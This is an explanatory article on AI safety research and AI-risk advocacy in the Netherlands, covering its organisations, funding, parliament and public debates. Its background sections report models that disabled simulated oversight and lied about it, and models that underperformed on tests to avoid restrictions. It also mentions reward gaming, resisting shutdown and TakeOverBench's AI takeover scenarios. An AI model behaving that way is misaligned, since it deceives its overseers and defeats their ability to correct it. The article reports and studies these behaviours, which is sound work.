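# AI safety research and public advocacy on AI risk in the Netherlands: universities, the Existential Risk Observatory, PauseAI and parliament

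## Background: the people, institutions and ideas involved

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse or because people lose control of them. In the Netherlands, researchers study it at universities in Amsterdam, Delft, Eindhoven and elsewhere, while campaigners try to convince the public and politicians that advanced AI could endanger humanity's survival. Two campaign organisations began in the country, the Existential Risk Observatory in Amsterdam in 2021 and PauseAI in Utrecht in 2023. The lower house of parliament passed a motion on AI safety research in the spring of 2023. Some Dutch academics think the campaigners' central claims are wrong.

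### Existential risk and advanced AI

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He sorted risks by how many people they affect and by whether the victims can recover. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal. The definition excludes a conventional world war, because humanity could eventually rebuild, and includes a world in which people survive but can never again improve their condition.

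Bostrom also counts something as a risk if the best knowledge of the time gives some probability of disaster, even if there later proves to have been no danger. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not, but the test was still an existential risk on Bostrom's definition. This definition matters for the politics of AI because much of the case for acting rests on the size of the possible loss and on nobody being able to rule it out.

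Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to do the full range of intellectual work that people do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts with an advisory panel that includes a Dutch nominee, calls AGI hypothetical and defines it as AI that matches or surpasses humans on all or almost all cognitive tasks. The report distinguishes AGI from general-purpose AI, its term for systems that can handle a variety of tasks, as today's chatbots do. Superintelligence is AI that exceeds the best humans in nearly all fields. In Bostrom's illustration of the danger, someone asks a superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. The harm comes from a badly specified goal and enough power to carry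 it through, without any malice.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. This is hard because developers train modern systems on examples and feedback instead of writing their behaviour line by line, and they cannot fully predict the result. Sometimes they reward only a stand-in for what they want. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers any more correct. In another, researchers trained a game-playing agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Dutch policy texts often use "alignment" more loosely, for agreement with society's values, so the word can refer to either an engineering problem or a political one.

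Interpretability is research into what the internal parts of a neural network compute. A neural network, the kind of program behind current general-purpose AI, consists of layers of connected nodes. Each connection has a strength, stored as a number, which training adjusts to improve the outputs. A developer can look up all of these numbers and still not know why the system gave a particular answer. Safety researchers hope interpretability will expose behaviour that ordinary testing misses, which is a practical concern now that models regularly recognise test questions as tests.

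### The worry about losing control

The basic fear is that one or more AI systems will operate outside anyone's control, and that regaining control will be impractical or impossible. According to Bengio and colleagues, three conditions would all have to be met. The systems would need the right abilities, such as evading oversight, carrying out long plans and surviving attempts to shut them down. They would also need a tendency to use those abilities against people's intentions, either because somebody instructed them to or because they were misaligned. A system with the wrong goal, for example, might resist shutdown because it cannot reach the goal once it is off. Finally, people would have to deploy the systems in a setting that gives them the opportunity to use these abilities. An agent with access to cloud servers might be able to copy itself in ways that a customer-service chatbot could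 not.

Experts disagree about all three. Some consider human extinction a plausible outcome. Others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. There is some experimental support for each view. In laboratory tests, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about this. Other models scored lower than usual on ability tests when researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. These situations were staged, and in February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at levels that would enable a loss of control.

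That judgement was soon out of date. By August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) described early signs that highly autonomous, goal-directed systems are "an imminent concern", and recommended continuous monitoring of models with the strongest hacking abilities. In October, however, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) warned that regulators who overestimate the risk may neglect harms that are more immediate and easier to measure, though it still recommended continued monitoring and research. South Korea's AI safety institute counts loss of control as part of its job, while its American counterpart concentrates on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

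Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". They may lock in ineffective measures if they act early, but if they wait for proof, it may come only with the damage itself. Much of the Dutch debate about AI risk is about which of these mistakes is worse.

### Parliament, parties and motions

The House of Representatives (Tweede Kamer) is the directly elected lower house of the Dutch parliament and has 150 seats. Voters elect it by proportional representation, with the whole country as one district, so a party needs only about 0.67% of the vote to win a seat. In 2021, 17 parties won seats. No party has come near a majority since this system began in 1917, so parties govern in coalitions, usually after months of negotiation. The talks after the October 2025 election took 117 days and produced a minority cabinet under Prime Minister Rob Jetten. Its three parties, the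 social-liberal D66, the conservative-liberal VVD and the Christian-democratic CDA, hold 66 seats. This is ten short of a majority, so opposition parties can pass a motion over the coalition's objections if enough of them agree.

Small parties divide their work strictly, and the average party in the House had nine seats at the start of the 2021 term (Louwerse and Van Vonno, *Parliamentary Politics in the Netherlands*, 2024). Each party appoints a spokesperson for each policy area, who has considerable room to decide the party's exact position within its manifesto and, for governing parties, the coalition agreement. On a specialised subject such as AI, a campaign group may therefore be able to win a whole party's votes by convincing one member.

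A motion (motie) is a short text by which the House asks the government to do something. It is not legally binding, except for a motion of no confidence, which forces a minister or the whole cabinet to resign. Members can introduce motions in any plenary debate, and Louwerse and Van Vonno report that the number rose from a few hundred a year in the 1970s to over 5,000 a year in the early 2020s. Motions take little effort, attract attention and force other parties to take a position. Louwerse and Van Vonno also mention concern that overuse has made motions less effective at changing policy. A successful motion on AI safety is therefore good evidence that a majority was willing to back a request in public, but rather weak evidence that the government did anything it would not have done anyway.

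Ministers give a verdict on each motion before the vote. The Tweede Kamer's *beoordelingskader voor moties* (2024), a letter from the then Speaker, Martin Bosma, sets out five possible verdicts, for use from 19 November 2024:

- "oordeel Kamer" (up to the House): the minister has no objection and thinks the motion adds something to existing policy
- "ontraden" (advised against): the minister objects to the content, for example on legal, financial or political grounds
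- "overbodig" (superfluous): the motion supports existing policy, repeats a promise already made or states the obvious
- "ontijdig" (premature): the minister has asked the member to hold the motion back, for instance until more information arrives, and the member has refused
- "onaanvaardbaar" (unacceptable): the minister objects so strongly that adoption could put the minister's own position or the cabinet's at stake

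If the House passes a motion that the cabinet advised against, the cabinet must explain as soon as possible, without being asked, how it will carry the motion out. For any other motion that passes, the member who proposed it has to request this explanation through a committee, so a motion the cabinet didn't advise against can more easily be forgotten.

### The main organisations

The Existential Risk Observatory is an Amsterdam foundation that tries to reduce existential risk by informing public debate. The software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma started PauseAI, a volunteer movement that wants an international halt to training the most powerful general AI systems. The Observatory has said it overlaps significantly with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find, by evidence and argument, where effort and money do the most good.

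Two public bodies advise on the subject. The Netherlands Scientific Council for Government Policy (WRR) advises the government on long-term questions, and the Rathenau Instituut studies the social effects of technology and informs parliament.

Researchers at the University of Amsterdam study the inner workings of neural networks and the theory of how AI systems learn from human feedback. Philosophers in Delft and Eindhoven work on building values into technology and on "meaningful human control", the requirement that an autonomous system respond to human reasons and that its actions be traceable to a responsible person. A looser group of academic sceptics rejects claims that AGI is coming, along with much of the talk of extinction.

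### The spring of 2023

Few Dutch newspaper readers would have come across the idea that AI could cause human extinction before 2023. The Existential Risk Observatory counted seven articles on existential risk and AI in the national print media in 2021, excluding two it had placed itself.

The American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within about two months it had an estimated 100 million users, and on 14 March 2023 OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to step in if the laboratories did not stop. Thousands of people signed, including the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio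 and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, but no leading laboratory paused.

At the start of May Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of neural networks, left Google and began to warn about the technology in public. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It was easier to sign than the March letter because it included no call to stop any work. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Hinton and Bengio. Editors and members of parliament found it harder to dismiss a warning from the people building the systems than the same warning from a small foundation in Amsterdam. PauseAI started in Utrecht in the weeks between the March letter and the May statement.

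### Timeline, 2021 to 2026

- January 2021: The Dutch cabinet resigns over the childcare benefits scandal.
- May 2021: Otto Barten and others found the Existential Risk Observatory in Amsterdam.
- November 2021: The WRR publishes *Opgave AI*, its advice to the government on AI.
- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- 22 March 2023: The Future of Life Institute publishes its open letter calling for a pause.
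- Spring 2023: The House of Representatives passes a motion on AI safety research.
- May 2023: Joep Meindertsma starts PauseAI in Utrecht.
- 30 May 2023: The Center for AI Safety publishes its statement on extinction risk.
- November 2023: PauseAI protests outside the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England.
- 13 May 2024: Protesters in thirteen countries call for a pause ahead of the AI summit in Seoul.
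- November 2024: Barten proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in *TIME*.
- 29 October 2025: Dutch voters elect a new House of Representatives.
- February 2026: Bengio and colleagues publish the second *International AI Safety Report*.
- 23 February 2026: The Jetten minority cabinet takes office.
- March 2026: PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute are among the backers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026).
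- August 2026: WeMove Europe's *AI voor mensen, niet voor techmiljardairs!* (2026), a Dutch-language petition, calls for an EU-led pause on dangerous AI systems.
- 14 September 2026: AI companies intensify their own calls for a slowdown, according to Euronews' *AI makers step up calls for a slowdown* (2026).
- Late 2026: The ZZD-coalitie, a Dutch alliance for "careful and caring" digitalisation, criticises State Secretary Willemijn Aerdts's national vision on AI.

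## Effective altruist and rationalist networks in the Netherlands

Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory and Joep Meindertsma of PauseAI both say that lectures by Nick Bostrom influenced them, according to *Losgeslagen superintelligentie*, an article in the weekly *De Groene Amsterdammer* (van Heezik, 2023). People usually start with Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019). The usual website is LessWrong, home of the "rationalist" community, whose members try to reason better and have argued there about superintelligent machines since 2009.

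Effective altruists reached the same conclusion by thinking about charity. If people not yet born count, preventing extinction looks like an extremely good use of a donation, because every future life depends on it. People who accept this argument often conclude they should work on the problem themselves, and the movement's websites advertise jobs in it.

### From student groups to paid work

In the Netherlands, people who had read about AI safety usually turned next to a student group. Utrecht's effective altruism students launched an AI safety group alongside one on alternative proteins, according to *Updates from the Dutch EA community*. Jan Wehner, a computer science student at Delft, told the university paper Delta in *Humans of TU Delft* that he and a group of students wanted to help others there reduce the risks of AI. The Tilburg AI Safety Initiative works mainly on governance.

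These groups taught a reading and discussion course called AI Safety Fundamentals and held hackathons, short events at which teams try out a small research project. When HenningB and Herbert (2023), in *Dutch AI Safety Coordination Forum*, asked the organisers for their numbers, they got the following:

| City | Completed the course | Attended hackathons |
|---|---|---|
| Delft | 48 | 55 |
| Groningen | 40 | 7 |
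| Utrecht | 35 | 0 |
| Amsterdam | 20 | 6 |
| Tilburg | 19 | 6 |
| Total | 162 | 74 |

A much larger audience, more than 1,500 people, attended an online talk by OpenAI researchers that the organiser Jelle Donders arranged for Amsterdam, Delft, Eindhoven and Groningen. But there was little to do after the course. The groups complained of too few jobs, practical projects and senior academics willing to supervise. They agreed to try out three activities for course graduates by mid-2024, such as a mentorship programme, and to form working groups for this and other goals. By the second meeting it was clear that nobody had time for the working groups, and HenningB and Herbert expected the forum to continue mainly as a place to exchange information.

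Some people did find paid work. *EA Netherlands* (Herbert and mariekedev, 2026) describes a mathematics graduate who took technical training, found an internship through a WhatsApp group, contributed to a widely used framework for testing language models and then got a full-time research job. It also describes a computer science graduate who volunteered with a local AI safety group, heard a talk about European AI policy at a national retreat, won a policy fellowship and then moved to a research post. Herbert and mariekedev chose these stories as illustrations, so the stories give little indication of how many people find work this way.

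### EA Netherlands

Herbert and mariekedev were the co-directors of EA Netherlands, the national organisation that supports the effective altruism community. They count about 750 active members and 16 local groups. By their figures, the Dutch community is the fourth largest in the world, and Amsterdam is the largest hub outside Britain and the United States. The median age is 32, and most members have jobs. The organisation runs an office in Amsterdam with eight desks, where 36 to 39 different people work in a typical month. In December 2025, 517 people attended its conference in the city.

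People in the Netherlands now find effective altruism through advertising as well as through books and forums. EA Netherlands hired an agency to advertise its introductory course, and by mid-2025 more than half of the applications came through Instagram. The number of people finishing the course rose from 36 in 2024 to 87 in 2025. Early results from a survey that EA Netherlands commissioned suggest that only 0.5% to 1.5% of the Dutch population really know what effective altruism is.

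There is some evidence that the network changes careers. EA Netherlands paid an outside firm to interview 24 people who had been in contact with it over the previous three or four years. The interviewers did not know which organisation they were evaluating, which makes flattering answers less likely. Eighteen of the 24 linked EA Netherlands to a concrete change in their work or studies, and many of these moves were into AI safety. However, all of them had sought out the community, and some would probably have taken the same jobs without it.

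### The Amsterdam AI Safety Initiative

PhD students at the University of Amsterdam started the Amsterdam AI Safety Initiative in September 2023. Leonard Bereska, one of its founders, called that year's AI breakthroughs and the open letter on pausing large training runs a "wake-up call" (Stoop, *Initiative for safe Artificial Intelligence at UvA marks 1 year anniversary*, 2024). He said open academic debate about such "science-fictional" systems had been unheard of at the university until then.

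That autumn the Amsterdam AI Safety Initiative held a public panel sponsored by ELLIS, a European network of machine learning researchers. Ajeya Cotra, who led grantmaking on technical AI safety at the American foundation Open Philanthropy and was known for a long report forecasting when transformative AI would arrive, gave the keynote. Four academics then discussed the subject: Tim Bakker, Eric Nalisnick and Iris Groen of the University of Amsterdam, and Jakub Tomczak of Eindhoven University of Technology. Only Bakker, a PhD researcher in machine learning, had previously spoken publicly about existential risk. Nalisnick worked on probabilistic modelling, Groen on human vision and Tomczak on generative models. The organisers first asked which risk worried the panel most, and the options included misuse, concentrated power and social bias as well as an AI takeover. The initiative was thus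 bringing the subject to ordinary AI researchers without requiring them to accept the extinction argument first.

The group grew from a handful of researchers to 60 students and PhD students within a year. Bereska also approached lecturers one by one and persuaded some to include AI safety in their courses. This may last longer than the student group, whose members will graduate. Herbert and mariekedev mention that a marketing professional who got involved through a rationality workshop recently helped revive an AI safety group in Amsterdam, probably the same one, and now co-directs it.

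AI Safety Amsterdam, as the group now calls itself, is active again. It advertised technical and governance courses for early 2026, with a curriculum written by BlueDot Impact, and has a small interpretability group of master's students. A newer body, the Dutch Network for AI Safety, launched at BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Meet-up Amsterdam*, an evening for which 37 people signed up. Aithos, a research organisation, came out of a retreat in 2024. EA Netherlands held three AI safety co-working days in 2025, with 44 attendees in all, only 9% of whom were new to effective altruism. The Dutch scene has more organisations in 2026 than it had in 2023, but involves many of the same people.

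### Who links the organisations

A few people connect research, campaigning and policy. Barten, a physicist and energy engineer who previously sold an electric-car charging company, directs the Observatory. He is also secretary of Stichting PauseAI, the Dutch foundation behind the international movement, so the two organisations' support for the same proposal is not fully independent. Meindertsma chairs the foundation, which dates from 13 February 2024. PauseAI's *Legal Information* states that board members are unpaid.

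Bakker spoke to public audiences about AI risk while working in a machine learning group. Leon Lang studied the theory of learning from human feedback at the University of Amsterdam and has co-written a paper with Stuart Russell. Mark Brakel, who is Dutch, has led policy work at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter. Someone from the institute also co-wrote one of the Observatory's early newspaper articles. James Herbert of EA Netherlands helped set up the 2023 forum, which brought together PauseAI, the Observatory and the university groups.

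### Where the money came from

The founders of the Existential Risk Observatory paid for it themselves when it began in 2021. Its best-documented outside donor is Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype and co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Tallinn gives much of his money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which assesses applicants and recommends grants. In the first half of 2022, the fund recommended that Tallinn give $44,000 towards the Observatory's general costs, and it lists no other grant to the organisation. Redwood Research, an American AI safety group, received $1,274,000 in the same round.

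Barten has also named the Long-Term Future Fund, which effective altruists run, and the Brussels think tank ICFG as past supporters. He called all of these amounts "relatively modest". In November 2024 the Observatory had enough money left for about five months. Barten said then that a public debate cost about $20,000, so Tallinn's grant would have paid for two.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists no funding for PauseAI before 2026. In that year's round, Stichting PauseAI received $1,017,000 from Jaan Tallinn and $480,000 from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, for PauseAI Global, plus $38,000 from Tallinn for the German branch.

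EA Netherlands spent about €197,000 on its operations in its latest grant period. Most of this came from programmes of the Centre for Effective Altruism, the movement's main international organisation, which also funded the conference at a cost of another €181,000. The wider network also depends on a small set of donors. Of 24 people who answered a survey about the Amsterdam office, 17 had received money from funders close to effective altruism, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Moskovitz's Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy).

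### Do the donors steer the debate?

Roel Dobbe, a computer scientist at TU Delft, told van Heezik that superintelligence is a convenient subject for technology companies because it moves attention from present problems to possible future ones, which helps them avoid regulation. He said that millions go into think tanks on the subject, and that prizes and scholarships tempt students at top universities to take it up. Van Heezik added that Tallinn and Moskovitz had a commercial motive as early investors in Anthropic. The AI company competes by presenting itself as the safe one, so public worry about safety could make their shares more valuable.

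Meindertsma replied that the fight at OpenAI in November 2023, when the board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman, proved there was no conspiracy. He saw it as a struggle within the industry between people who want to make money and worried scientists. He also denied that the two sets of concerns conflict, because people who fear extinction tend to care about the other dangers of AI as well. Van Heezik did not allege a conspiracy either, and saw the donors as rivals. The OpenAI affair is good evidence that some insiders are sincere, but Altman was back within five days after pressure from Microsoft and the staff, which fits Dobbe's view of who wins such fights.

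Van Heezik's article is unreliable on some of the background. It lists Tallinn as a co-founder of the Observatory, but the founders ran it on their own money for months before he gave it anything. It also describes Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute as a private body founded by technology billionaires. The institute was part of Oxford University, although it took a lot of money from such donors. The label "movement of tech billionaires" also fits effective altruism poorly in the Netherlands, where the typical member is an employee in their early thirties.

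The founders already held this belief before they received donations, so it cannot have come from their donors. Donors also did not dictate the one change of message that van Heezik documents. In June 2023 Meindertsma helped to launch a petition, "Politiek, neem controle over AI" ("Politicians, take control of AI"). His first draft gave existential risk more space, but he expected fewer people to sign that version, so he cut it back in favour of prejudice, disinformation and privacy. The digital rights groups Bits of Freedom and Waag Futurelab still refused to sign.

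A weaker form of the charge is harder to answer. Donors can influence the debate by choosing which organisations survive, without telling anybody what to say. An organisation with enough money for five months has to consider what its likely funders care about, and a fund with "survival" in its name is unlikely to support a group that considers extinction a distraction. Private money has in this way made one side of the Dutch debate larger than it would otherwise have been. Whether that is a distortion or a useful correction depends on whether the risk is real.

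The commercial motive has looked less convincing since 2026. PauseAI wants to stop the training runs on which Anthropic's business depends. A sceptic could answer that this demand has little chance of success, so an investor would not lose money by supporting it. Even so, giving PauseAI $1.5 million would be an unlikely way for investors to promote their own shares.

### Protest and mainstream effective altruism

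Effective altruists were long wary of raising existential risk with the public. When the Existential Risk Observatory introduced itself to them in 2021, it addressed their likely objections that public warnings might cause panic or passivity, make the issue partisan, or crowd out other important subjects. Some also feared "information hazards", true information that helps someone do harm. The Observatory replied that newspapers had already covered existential risk without visible damage, and it chose to work mainly through traditional media.

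PauseAI went further, and in May 2023 its supporters demonstrated outside OpenAI in San Francisco and Google DeepMind in London, companies where people from the same networks worked. EA Netherlands and PauseAI still differ in method. For 2026, EA Netherlands plans better courses and more regular in-person events, and its published priorities include no protests. PauseAI plans to recruit volunteers, train them as advocates and organise demonstrations.

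The two camps were never entirely separate in the Netherlands. At the 2023 forum, the groups jointly listed "not enough activism and public awareness" among the problems. Individual donors also differed. *Where I am donating in 2024*, written by an effective altruist, ranked PauseAI's American branch among the top five candidates and placed PauseAI Global and the Observatory one tier lower, among groups to fund if there were more money. Two years later, Moskovitz, whose foundation had long been effective altruism's largest funder, was personally helping to fund the protest movement.

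## How the Existential Risk Observatory uses media and public debates

### The founding idea

Otto Barten traces the Existential Risk Observatory to a lecture he attended in London around 2019. Anders Sandberg, a futurist then at the same Oxford institute as Nick Bostrom, argued in the lecture that humanity might well go extinct because of technology it is building. Barten told Fleming (2024), in *Ban Advanced Future AI Before It Is Too Late?*, that he was shocked to find nobody making a structured effort to prevent most of these outcomes.

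He started the foundation in May 2021. Joep Sauren, an entrepreneur, was treasurer, and Marko van der Wal, who worked at a large publishing house, was secretary. That August the Existential Risk Observatory published its theory of change, an account of how it expected its work to reduce existential risk. Researchers in the field were busy with research and rarely explained it to outsiders, and most people had never heard of existential risk. The founders expected that greater public awareness would bring more talent, funding and institutes. They also expected people who already knew about the problem to give it higher priority, and a wider variety of people to work on it, which should make the response more robust.

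Regulation was not on that list, but the Observatory had added it to the theory by 2023. In November 2024, Barten called low awareness a major reason why AI safety bills such as California's SB-1047 fail. "Why solve a problem one does not see in the first place?" he wrote. SB-1047 doesn't fit this explanation well, because the state legislature passed it before the governor vetoed it. Adding regulation still changed what the Observatory had to achieve, since a few hundred well-placed readers could supply new researchers and donors, but passing a law requires politicians who think their voters care. Barten told Fleming that an international treaty might be hard to get while only 15% of Americans were aware that AI could cause extinction.

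*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) casts doubt on the first link in this chain. It argues that people react badly to warnings about extinction by AI because they avoid reminders of their own death, misjudge exponential growth and struggle to engage with a danger unconnected to their own lives. A reader could therefore accept the argument and do nothing about it. The Observatory surveys readers of its articles on whether they have started to connect AI with human extinction, which leaves this objection largely unanswered.

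### Opinion articles, from De Telegraaf to TIME

The Observatory began with opinion articles in newspapers. It thought newspapers would leave room for a careful message, while social media posts might have to be sensational to attract attention. Newspapers also lent the message credibility that the new foundation lacked. Barten's team found academics willing to write with them, hired a freelance publicist with journalistic experience, approached journalists who had shown an interest in the subject, and tried again when an article was rejected. In 2021 they placed one article in De Telegraaf, the country's largest newspaper, and one in the Amsterdam paper Het Parool.

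Two more followed in 2022 in another large newspaper. They proposed easy first steps for the Dutch government, such as funding more AI safety research. The House of Representatives asked for much the same thing in spring 2023, though its members may have got the idea elsewhere.

The team also learned that most persuasion happened in person. It held a drinks evening where journalists, effective altruists and other opinion-formers could talk to each other. A journalist planning a long article on the subject suggested a public debate at a leading Amsterdam venue. The articles were by now useful as an introduction, whether or not they had changed many minds.

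Barten then moved on to the American magazine TIME. The list of articles in TIME's *Otto Barten* shows how his message changed:

- February 2023: "Why Uncontrollable AI Looks More Likely Than Ever"
- July 2023: "An AI Pause Is Humanity's Best Bet For Preventing Extinction"
- May 2024: "How to Hit Pause on AI"
- November 2024: "There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem"

The first headline is about a danger, while the last promotes the treaty that Barten proposed that month. Barten and Meindertsma wrote the July 2023 article two months after PauseAI began. The Observatory still described its work as informing the public debate, but it was now campaigning for a particular outcome. In November 2024 Barten counted about 20 other media items over the previous two years. He estimated that $35,000 would pay for two articles in leading media and ten supporting ones, but admitted that he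 could not cleanly separate this work from the rest.

### Early targets and results

The founders set themselves measurable targets, which is unusual for a campaign this small.

| Target | Result |
|---|---|
| Online conference in October 2021 | Held, with academics from Cambridge, Harvard and Groningen among the speakers |
| 25% more Dutch articles on existential risk by the end of March 2022 | Two articles of its own on top of seven by others, a rise of 29% |
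| Three articles in leading Dutch media in 2022 | At least two |
| Three articles in leading American media in 2022 | First TIME article in February 2023, third in May 2024 |
| Outside funding in 2022 | Obtained |

The Observatory met the 25% target easily, with two articles of its own. These showed that it could get published, but not that it could change what other people wrote. A prominent newspaper columnist taking up the subject in 2022 was a better sign of influence. After ChatGPT came out, coverage would have grown even without the Observatory, so the number of articles is no longer a good measure of its influence.

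The Observatory fell short of its American target, though perhaps not completely, since Salon's undated author page, *Otto Barten*, shows that he has written for that American site too. The founders had also hoped that others might copy their organisation in countries where it could do more good. Instead, the Observatory mostly reached other countries itself, first through TIME and then through events.

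### An evening with Stuart Russell

In 2023 the Observatory held a debate, *Existential risks of artificial intelligence*, at Pakhuis de Zwijger in Amsterdam. The main speaker, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, took part by video link. The debate was about whether people could control an AI able to do any cognitive task as well as they can, and what policymakers could do now.

The Existential Risk Observatory later described its strategy as bringing members of parliament together with authorities on the subject, so that the authorities would influence them. Barten's team had already met several MPs and their assistants. It believed that articles in the mainstream press, a good network and concrete policy proposals helped to get these meetings. It also had a volunteer lobbyist as well as the publicist.

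Two MPs agreed to join the panel. Queeny Rajkowski handled digitalisation and cybersecurity for the VVD, then the largest governing party, and Lammert van Raan covered IT and privacy for the Party for the Animals. They were useful people to convince because they were their parties' spokespeople on the subject. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, Nandi Robijns of the Interior Ministry and Tim Bakker of the University of Amsterdam also sat on the panel.

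The evening opened with an introduction and clips from documentaries. Russell then spoke and took questions from the audience. A panel followed, for which the organisers had written questions, sent them to the speakers in advance, and chosen a moderator who already knew the subject. All 320 seats were taken. Tickets were free, and the organisers advertised through the venue, a technology newsletter, social media and effective altruist WhatsApp groups, so a fair part of the audience was probably already sympathetic.

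The event cost less than €2,000, mostly for the venue. This excludes labour, which was about four weeks of full-time work for two senior team members, spread over three months. Barten's later estimate of $20,000 per event included working hours, travel and hotels, so it is a better guide for anyone planning a similar event.

Afterwards both MPs asked for a follow-up meeting with the organisers and the other panellists, which is stronger evidence of interest than polite remarks on the night. One of them suggested "what politics should do" as the topic. One journalist in the audience said that existential risk from AI was "now suddenly a thing", and another interviewed Russell. The Observatory was cautious about what would follow, since this was one of fifty issues for the two MPs and they probably did not yet understand it thoroughly. At best, it thought, they might make time for more experts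 and use its input when drafting questions and motions. The evening cannot have led to the motion on AI safety research, because the House had already passed it.

### The missing sceptic

The Observatory chose not to invite anyone who doubted the risk. It thought a sceptic might make the evening less likely to achieve its goals, and that people could hear the opposing view in many other debates and articles. Several attendees complained that there was too little debate, since most of the panellists agreed with each other. One reader of the Observatory's account suggested calling the next event a "discussion".

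Because nobody disputed the premise, the panel could spend its time on what a government might do, and the MPs left wanting to discuss that. The lineup also avoided suggesting to newcomers that experts are evenly divided, as a panel with one speaker on each side can do whatever the real balance is. These were advantages for an organisation trying to get a neglected subject onto the agenda.

The argument that sceptics get a hearing elsewhere is weaker for MPs. The public as a whole may hear them, but an MP with fifty issues might attend only one evening about AI risk. Rajkowski and van Raan would then hear the objections later, perhaps from a colleague or a lobbyist, and might wonder why the organisers had left those objections out. The Observatory told other organisers that mistakes usually just make an event less effective and that they should err on the side of doing too much, but this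 advice doesn't account for lost trust.

A critic might also have agreed with the organisers more than they expected. Roel Dobbe of TU Delft told van Heezik later that year that aligning an AI system with human values cannot make it safe, because safety depends on how and in what context people use it. Barten also rejects alignment as a way to make an uncontrollable AI safe. He told Fleming that such an AI, acting on some philosopher's description of "our values", would almost certainly create a dystopia. The two men disagree about extinction, but both want governments to restrain the companies. An MP might have found that shared position more useful than hearing from more speakers who already agreed with each other.

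### A second evening and the summits

The programme for the second evening at Pakhuis de Zwijger included Hind Dekker-Abdulaziz, the D66 MP who had submitted the motion on AI safety research. The opening speaker, again by video link, was Connor Leahy, head of the London AI safety company Conjecture, and the panel included Brakel and PauseAI's Joep Meindertsma. Pakhuis de Zwijger presented the risk as something more and more people recognised. It also promised experts in AI ethics, but none of the speakers it named was a declared sceptic.

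The Observatory then took the format to Britain before the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. At an event in London, the Observatory and Conjecture asked what the best and worst outcomes of the summit would be for humanity. The speakers included the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and the British MP Sir Robert Buckland. The two organisations held a second event, *AI Summit Talks featuring Professor Stuart Russell*, just outside Bletchley Park on the eve of the summit, with 260 places. In *Announcing #AISummitTalks featuring Professor Stuart Russell*, the Observatory justified the event by arguing that the summit had only 150 invitees, so society would have no say.

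For the Seoul summit, the Existential Risk Observatory held its talks online on 21 May 2024, five days after Barten's third TIME article. Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, was to open the event and Yoshua Bengio to give the keynote. The panel included journalists from NRC, TIME and The Economist. Bengio was also the keynote speaker for a debate in Paris around the AI Action Summit of February 2025. The Observatory's *AI Safety Debate with prof. Yoshua Bengio* shows 48 people registered for that debate. Jaan Tallinn, one of the Observatory's donors, was on the programme of all four summit events.

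Barten has said that these events helped to shift the summits' narratives towards concern for existential risk, but there is little evidence for this. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had already quoted the statement on extinction risk in a speech on 26 October 2023, before the talks outside Bletchley Park. The Observatory itself complained in its invitation to the Paris debate that the summit there was paying relatively little attention to AI safety.

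The events did bring in Dutch officials. The programme near Bletchley Park included Ron Roozendaal, a senior official for digitalisation at the Interior Ministry, and the one in Paris included Emma Verhoeff, who led a team on new technologies at the Foreign Ministry. Civil servants often stay in their field longer than MPs, so they may have been the more valuable guests.

### TakeOverBench

In its newer research, the Observatory tries to answer how close an AI takeover is and how it would happen, two questions politicians soon ask when warned about one. On 22 January 2026 it launched TakeOverBench, a website made with PauseAI that tracks how far AI systems have progressed towards being able to take over.

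TakeOverBench starts from nine dangerous capabilities that Toby Shevlane and colleagues listed in 2023, including hacking, manipulation, long-term planning and the ability to spread copies of itself. For each capability, the developers looked for public benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI systems. They then linked the capabilities to four takeover scenarios. In the simplest, an AI improves itself until people can no longer control it, which requires only skill at AI development. In another, AI systems in powerful positions collude, which requires long-term planning, political strategy and awareness of their own situation. Takeover by persuasion requires six capabilities, and takeover with weapons of mass destruction requires seven.

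PauseAI and Existential Risk Observatory's *Releasing TakeOverBench.com* acknowledged that many scores were old and that nobody had run RepliBench, a test of whether AI can copy itself, in almost a year. It also acknowledged that nobody knew which scores would mean that a takeover had become possible.

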